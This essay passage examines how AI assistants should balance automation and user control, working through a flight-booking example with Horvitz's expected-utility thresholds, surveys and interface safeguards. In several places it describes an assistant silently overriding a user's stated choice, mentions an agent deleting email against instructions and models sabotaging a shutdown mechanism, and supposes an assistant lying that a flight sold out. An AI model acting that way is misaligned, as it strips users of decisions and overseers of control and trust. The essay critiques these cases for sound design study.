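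The digital camera is one of Shneiderman's examples of a product that combines high automation with high human control. It contains a lot of AI, but users still take the picture they want. Wexelblat's blurred photographs complicate the example, because he had all of the camera's automation but much less control over the result than its owner would have had. How much control a product gives its user seems to depend on what that user knows.

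Someone who books a flight by comparing fares in a dozen browser tabs has high control but little automation, while an assistant that books it without asking her gives her the reverse. An assistant could provide high levels of both by searching every airline, reminding her how she felt after her last early flight, and buying the ticket she picks.

Control and automation can vary independently in this example because booking a flight has many parts, and the assistant can take over the searching and form-filling without choosing the flight. The choice itself still involves the old trade-off, since either her answer or the assistant's estimate determines which flight she gets. The framework therefore doesn't remove the conflict over who decides, but it does encourage designers to divide up a task before they automate it.

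Human-centered design doesn't rule out paternalism. Shneiderman warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation, and a later account, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), calls these dangers over-control and over-automation. His main case of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers were so sure of its automatic control system that they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. He approves of some safeguards against excessive human control, such as breathalysers that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars and ovens that stay locked above 600°F. The breathalyser protects other people on the road, but the oven lock mainly protects the cook, so a strict opponent of hard paternalism might object to it. The lock does, however, depend only on a measured temperature and not on an estimate of what the cook really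 wants.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz tried to combine agents with direct manipulation. His test program, LookOut, worked with Microsoft's Outlook mail software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save.

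Horvitz chose between these options by their expected value to the user. Let $p$ be the probability that she wants the help, $B$ the benefit of giving help she wants, and $C$ the cost of giving help she doesn't want. Acting is better than doing nothing when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

In the flight example, the later flight is either 10 points better for her than the one she ordered or 15 points worse. The threshold is therefore $15/(10+15)$, or 60%, as in the off-switch calculation.

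Besides acting or doing nothing, the program can ask the user whether she wants the action. An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking also helps less than doing what she wants. The program therefore has two thresholds for its estimate of how likely she is to want the action. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

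The off-switch calculation treated questions as free. Suppose instead that an interruption costs the user 1 point and that she answers wrongly 5% of the time. At 70% confidence, before counting the interruption, asking improves on silent booking by

$$(7 - 11.5 \times 0.05) - 2.5 \approx 3.9,$$

which is more than 1, so the assistant asks. At 95% confidence the improvement is

$$(9.5 - 10.25 \times 0.05) - 8.75 \approx 0.24,$$

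which is less than 1, so it books the later flight silently. With these numbers, the assistant obeys without comment below about 17% confidence, asks between 17% and 90%, and overrides her above 90%.

The penalty for interrupting her also depends on what she is doing. During a presentation, it might be 4 points. The assistant then asks only when the probability is between about 46% and 69%, so at 70% it changes her flight without telling her, and she loses the decision because she was busy. Horvitz's remedy would be better timing. LookOut learned how long people spend reading a message before they are ready for an offer of help, and a travel assistant could wait until the presentation is over, provided the fare lasts that long.

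But expected utility probably shouldn't decide whether an assistant replaces a flight the user has named. Horvitz designed his rule mainly for users who hadn't said what they wanted, and LookOut went no further than drafting an appointment that the user could discard. Replacing the flight is a different kind of act because it overrides a choice the user has stated.

Suppose designers forbid the assistant to replace a flight she named unless she agrees. It can then book the 6 a.m. flight at once or ask her first. Before subtracting the cost of interrupting her, asking is worth about 6.4 points if the assistant is 70% confident that she has made a mistake, and about 9 if it is 95% confident. Greater confidence therefore gives it more reason to speak up, whereas under the unrestricted rule high confidence leads it to stay silent. The assistant can still sensibly use the interruption cost to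 decide whether the matter is worth raising, which it isn't below 17% confidence.

LookOut also let users set the two thresholds, or the values that determine them. Few people would want to rate numerically how bad an unwanted flight would be, but they could easily choose "never change a flight I've named" from a menu. Users would then have picked the rule themselves and could look it up.

### Microsoft's guidelines

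Twenty years later Horvitz helped to write a broader set of recommendations. Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction in 2019. They cover a product's whole life, from a user's first encounter with it to later updates. Several bear directly on an assistant that may disagree with its user:

| Guideline, in substance | What it could mean for the flight assistant |
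|---|---|
| Make clear how well the system works | Tell her how often its guesses about her travel have been wrong |
| Make correction easy | Let her put back the 6 a.m. flight with one tap |
| Make clear why the system did what it did | Show her the complaints that prompted its warning |
| Provide global controls | Offer one setting that protects every flight she names |
| Notify users about changes | Warn her before an update that lets it buy with less approval |

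Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 popular products. The study tested whether designers could understand and apply the guidelines, but not whether products that follow them help people keep more control over their decisions.

Another guideline is to have the system ask, or do less, when it is uncertain about the user's goals. This is sensible, but like the off-switch game, it doesn't protect the user from a confident assistant. The global setting would protect her if she turned it on.

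Explanations may also do less than designers hope. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations without making their joint decisions more accurate, especially when the AI was wrong. A list of the user's past complaints about early flights might persuade her to take the later flight on the one occasion when she had a good reason for the early one.

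Shneiderman calls such company guidelines, including Microsoft's, helpful but insufficient. He thinks engineers need specific guidance, clear examples and criteria for judging their work. "Make correction easy" leaves a lot of room for argument. A more specific rule is that the assistant never buys a flight other than the one the user named unless she has confirmed the change, and engineers can test that on a thousand bookings before release.

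### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, considers people whom a study of users would miss. It combines three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth among them.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a technology affects and which values are at stake. The traveller is a direct stakeholder because she uses the assistant. Her sister never signed up for it, but she is an indirect stakeholder because the assistant reads her emails to predict when the traveller will want to fly. Designers would also have to define "control", which could mean approving every purchase or being able to cancel any purchase, because each definition leads to a different product.

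In an empirical investigation, the designers study the people concerned. They might interview users about times when software changed their plans, then give them a booking that differs from what they ordered and see whether they notice. They would also interview people like the sister, who may not mind an assistant reading that she'll be free on Saturday but may mind it reading about her hospital appointment.

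In a technical investigation, designers examine how particular features support or undermine the values they have identified. An assistant that compiles its memory in the background saves the user effort, but she may not be able to tell where a guess came from. Storing each guess with the message behind it would let her check and correct the guess, but it would also create another copy of the sister's words. Because of this trade-off, the designers might go back and ask what the sister would accept.

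The basic assistance game contains one human, so the sister's privacy counts only as far as the user cares about it. Value sensitive design considers the sister's interests from the beginning. But when the user's convenience conflicts with the sister's privacy, the method doesn't determine which should take priority. Critics have long complained that it needs an ethical theory to do so. In practice the company decides, and it has an interest in reading more mail.

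### How much people want to hand over

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, by how much of the task an AI should do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel had the highest average, 2.40, and mental health and emotional support the lowest, 1.51. Even for travel, only 21.1% of the ratings were 4, while 10.4% were 0.

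People who wanted some automation also described how the AI should do the task. The researchers could classify 2,156 of their 2,216 responses. People asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of responses, asked the AI to carry out the task in 48.0%, and asked for both in 25.6%. One person wanted an agent to find suitable times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work but a human stays involved or keeps final authority. The written answers support the part about involvement better than the part about authority, since only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final say. The other 91% may still want it, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and many people may have taken their own authority for granted. Someone who asks a travel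 agent to find a cheap flight doesn't usually add that the agent must not choose her destination.

The ratings offer some support for Shneiderman's separate scales. Once the researchers took trust and other factors into account, people who thought a task needed more collaboration with the AI didn't want it to do less of the work. But the researchers asked about collaboration, which is not quite the same as control. The respondents were also imagining agents rather than using them. Of these respondents, 61.9% had a positive attitude to AI, so warier people might answer differently.

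Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked more directly who should act. They gave 126 people, nearly all in Germany, 14 things that a car could do, such as adjusting a seat, sending a text message or overtaking. For each one, people chose one or more of five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What happens | Times chosen | The same level for a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
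| 0 | The user acts without help | 575 | She finds and books it herself |
| 1 | The system suggests and the user acts | 465 | It recommends a flight and she books it |
| 2 | The system acts if the user approves | 534 | It buys the flight after she says yes |
| 3 | The system acts unless the user vetoes | 258 | It buys the flight unless she says no |
| 4 | The system acts | 245 | It buys the flight |

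About three quarters of the choices were for levels 0 to 2, at which nothing happens until the user acts or agrees. People were most willing to let the car give weather updates (an average of 2.77) and adjust the lighting (2.48), and least willing to let it start a film (0.53). Overtaking scored higher (1.48) than sending a text message (1.15), although a mistake in overtaking could kill someone. This may be because people regard their messages as more personal than their driving.

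Survey respondents chose approval about twice as often as veto. The two are equivalent in the off-switch game because the human always sees the robot's plan and responds to it, but real users miss messages. If the user is asleep when the assistant proposes buying a ticket, it won't buy one if it needs approval, but it will if it needs only the absence of a veto. Designers have to decide what the assistant does when the user doesn't respond, and the survey suggests that most people would want it not to act.

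Preferences also varied a great deal. Differences between functions accounted for 20% of the variation and general differences between people for another 20%. The remaining 60% came from individuals' preferences about particular functions, mixed with random noise, which the survey couldn't separate. Zepf and colleagues trained models to predict suitable levels from a function's characteristics, such as its safety risk. The models ranked unseen functions reasonably well by average preference, but their predictions for individuals were barely better than recommending every level every time. These results are a good reason to give each user separate settings for separate tasks, and they suggest that an assistant would struggle to infer how much control a user wants.

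### Previews, limits, undo and profiles

Designers have several standard ways to give users control over software that acts for them, and each has conditions that are easy to overlook.

A preview shows the user what the assistant is about to do. Wheeler and colleagues describe a study in which 248 people used an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how much people trusted the agent, how well they judged when to trust it, and how well the two performed together. But a preview helps only if the user notices what is wrong with the plan. Most people in Yang's investment experiment sent the altered letter, even though they could read it first. A preview that marked where the booking differed from the request ("You asked for 6:00. This flight leaves at 10:00.") would probably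 work better than one that showed only the finished booking.

Limits set in advance, such as the \$9 minimum for the student's album in Kasbah, save the user from approving every step. But a spending limit wouldn't stop an agent from booking the 10 a.m. flight instead of the 6 a.m. one, since the two may cost the same. It also matters whether the software enforces the limit or the model is only told to respect it. If the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email had lacked permission to delete anything, it would have done no harm when it lost her instruction to wait.

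Reversible actions were central to direct manipulation, and Horvitz likewise advised designers to limit the harm of poor guesses. But an undo button can weaken an assistant's reason to ask. Suppose the user can cancel a wrong flight within a day, so that a mistake loses her 2 points instead of 15. Under Horvitz's rule, the confidence at which acting without asking becomes better than simply obeying falls from 60% to $2/(10+2)$, or about 17%. At 70% confidence, asking now improves on silent booking by only about 0.2 points, which is less than she loses by being interrupted. The assistant would change her flight and leave her to notice in time and change it back. By then she might have told her sister when to meet her. Undo therefore works best as a remedy for mistakes the assistant makes within its existing authority, and shouldn't become a reason to expand that authority.

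An editable profile applies Maes's principle that a user should be able to see the agent's model of her. ChatGPT's memory summary does this in part. But her corrections also have to last. If she deletes "prefers later flights" and the assistant infers it again from her mail the next day, it has treated her edit as just more evidence about her. Google's steakhouse recommendation was a similar failure. An assistant that treated the edit as her decision would stop using that inference until she restored it.

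### When controls fail

People stop reading requests that they nearly always approve. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of Android users paid attention to permissions when installing an app. An assistant that handles mail, travel and shopping could ask for approval far more often than a phone does. Wheeler and colleagues begin with an imagined user, Maya, whose agent has drafted an email to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a subscription and proposed a recipe before she finishes her coffee. She approves all four with a tap. They mean this as an example of welcome delegation, but she could equally have approved the new flight without checking it.

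A user who says yes to everything gains nothing from being asked, and the requests still interrupt her. Her approval may even make it harder for her to complain, since the company can point out that she agreed.

Asking less often would help. An assistant could ask only about purchases, messages to other people and departures from what she ordered. It could also make her own order the default, so that if she taps the main button without reading, she gets the 6 a.m. flight. An assistant that only maximised its estimate of her welfare would instead make the later flight the default, because at 70% confidence it expects that flight to be 2.5 points better.

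Interfaces can also force people to stop and think. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which such interfaces reduced overreliance on AI advice, but people found them less convenient. The inconvenience may be acceptable for an operation or a large payment. But if users had to stop and think for every flight, many would switch to the setting that allows all actions, which would leave them with less control than a lighter check.

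Other controls fail because people never find them. A setting that protects every flight a user names does nothing if she doesn't know it exists, so the default matters more than the range of settings. Whoever chooses the default is also guessing what people want. The survey of car functions suggests that no single level would suit everyone, and a designer knows much less about a particular user than an assistant with eight years of her mail. The designer's one advantage is being able to make cautious guesses that she can inspect and change.

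User testing improves those guesses only if it measures the right thing. In 1997 Shneiderman urged researchers to focus on how well users perform realistic tasks, measured by things like speed and errors, and to treat satisfaction as secondary. Silent booking might do very well on those measures, because it is quick and a user who likes her flight will report that she is satisfied. A test of whether she is still in charge would need to check whether she got what she had authorised, whether she knew of any change, and whether she could have stopped it.

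A hostile reviewer in The New Atlantis finds Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI* full of jargon and short of concrete examples, and thinks its layers of management, certification and regulation would hardly make people feel more empowered. The reviewer's more serious criticism is about who would be in control, because the driver is no longer the human at the centre of Shneiderman's design for cars. Shneiderman suggests that cars might eventually need less control from their drivers and get more supervision from regional centres, like those for air traffic, and that police and ambulance crews might be able to control nearby cars.

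Cars share the roads, so there are reasons to supervise them that don't apply to a woman choosing her own flight. But the same ambiguity affects assistants. A company could truthfully claim that humans oversee its product if its own staff reviewed the bookings, even if the traveller had no say in them. The reviewer also notes that Alexa, one of the products Shneiderman admires, has to gather a lot of information about its users to work. But the dismissal of outside oversight is too quick. An independent auditor could examine the assistant's code to see whether an update has loosened its limits, which a traveller can't do.

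### What each approach lacks

In an assistance game, how much the machine defers to the user depends on how uncertain it is. Designers can instead require deference for certain kinds of decisions. For example, they can require confirmation before any change to a named flight, however confident the assistant is, without needing a theory of which of the user's past choices were mistakes. Designers also have to settle details that the formal models leave out, such as what happens if the user doesn't reply and whether she can see the evidence behind a warning. They can also check assumptions, such as the 5% rate of wrong answers, by observing how people behave. If a test showed that hurried users approve nearly everything, both the interface and the calculation would have to change.

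Designers can't put a confirmation step in front of every choice. Booking one trip may involve hundreds of small decisions, from which sites to search to how to rank the results, and the user will want to hear about only a few. The formal work offers a way to identify those few, by weighing how much her answer would improve the decision against the burden of asking her. It also reveals side effects that a designer might miss. Apparent improvements, such as easier undo or access to more of her mail, can give an assistant that maximises expected value less reason to consult her.

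The formal work also deals with a machine that might get around its controls. Shneiderman wants people to treat computers as tools and to hold programmers and operators responsible for failures. He is right about responsibility, but his view offers little guidance on an assistant that works around obstacles to its goal, as some models did when they sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. A confirmation button protects the user only if the assistant can't buy the ticket without it and doesn't mislead her about what she is confirming. Designers can put the button where she will see it and test whether she understands it. They would also need to know whether the assistant predicts a better outcome from falsely telling her that the 6 a.m. flight has sold out.
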